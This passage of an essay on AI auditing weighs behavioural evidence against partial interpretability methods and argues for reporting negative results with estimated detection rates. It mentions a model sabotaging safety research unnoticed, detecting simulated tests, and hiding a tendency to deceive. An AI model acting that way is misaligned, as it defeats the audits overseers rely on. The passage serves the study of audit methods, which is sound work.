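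### Whether behaviour is enough, or only full understanding is

One objection to this procedure is that the white-box steps are unnecessary. A model affects its users through its behavior, so an auditor could measure that behavior and ignore the activations. On a dispositional account of values, much of having a value is also just behaving in certain ways.

For many claims, behavioral evidence is enough. A company with a million customer conversations can sample them and measure how often its assistant agrees with false statements, and a probe would add little. A model's behavior in real use can also be better evidence than any test. METR would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used it for weeks without a major incident.

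However, this kind of evidence arrives only after release and covers only harm that people notice. It also provides little information about situations that haven't come up yet, such as a chance to sabotage safety research without anyone finding out. Internal evidence is most useful for these situations, because an auditor can only simulate them and the model may detect the simulation.

The opposite objection is that only a full mechanistic understanding of a model would be enough for an audit. Every partial method misses something, such as the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and a bad value could be encoded in what it misses. Adding more partial methods might make an auditor more confident but no more accurate.

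This objection is strong only against sweeping claims that a model lacks something. An auditor needs only one sound experiment to show that a model represents a user's error, or that a certain direction affects its choices. Researchers could trace Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data without understanding the rest of the model. Nobody is close to fully understanding a leading model, so developers who waited for that would make release decisions without the evidence that partial methods can already provide.

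Even a full account of the mechanism would leave some audit questions unanswered, such as whether an assistant with a thousand separate honest habits values honesty. The auditor would still need to know which situations the model will encounter in use, since a harmful mechanism may matter only in some of them.

Because of this objection, an auditor should report a negative result with an estimate of how often the tests would detect the problem. For example, "the model has no hidden tendency to deceive" is too strong. The auditor could instead write, "Two tests found no hidden tendency to deceive, and we estimate that they would have found one in half of the models that have it." The developer can then judge whether the remaining risk is too high for a planned use. If it is, repeating the same tests will not lower it much, so the developer has to find a test that doesn't miss the same cases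 or restrict what the model can do.
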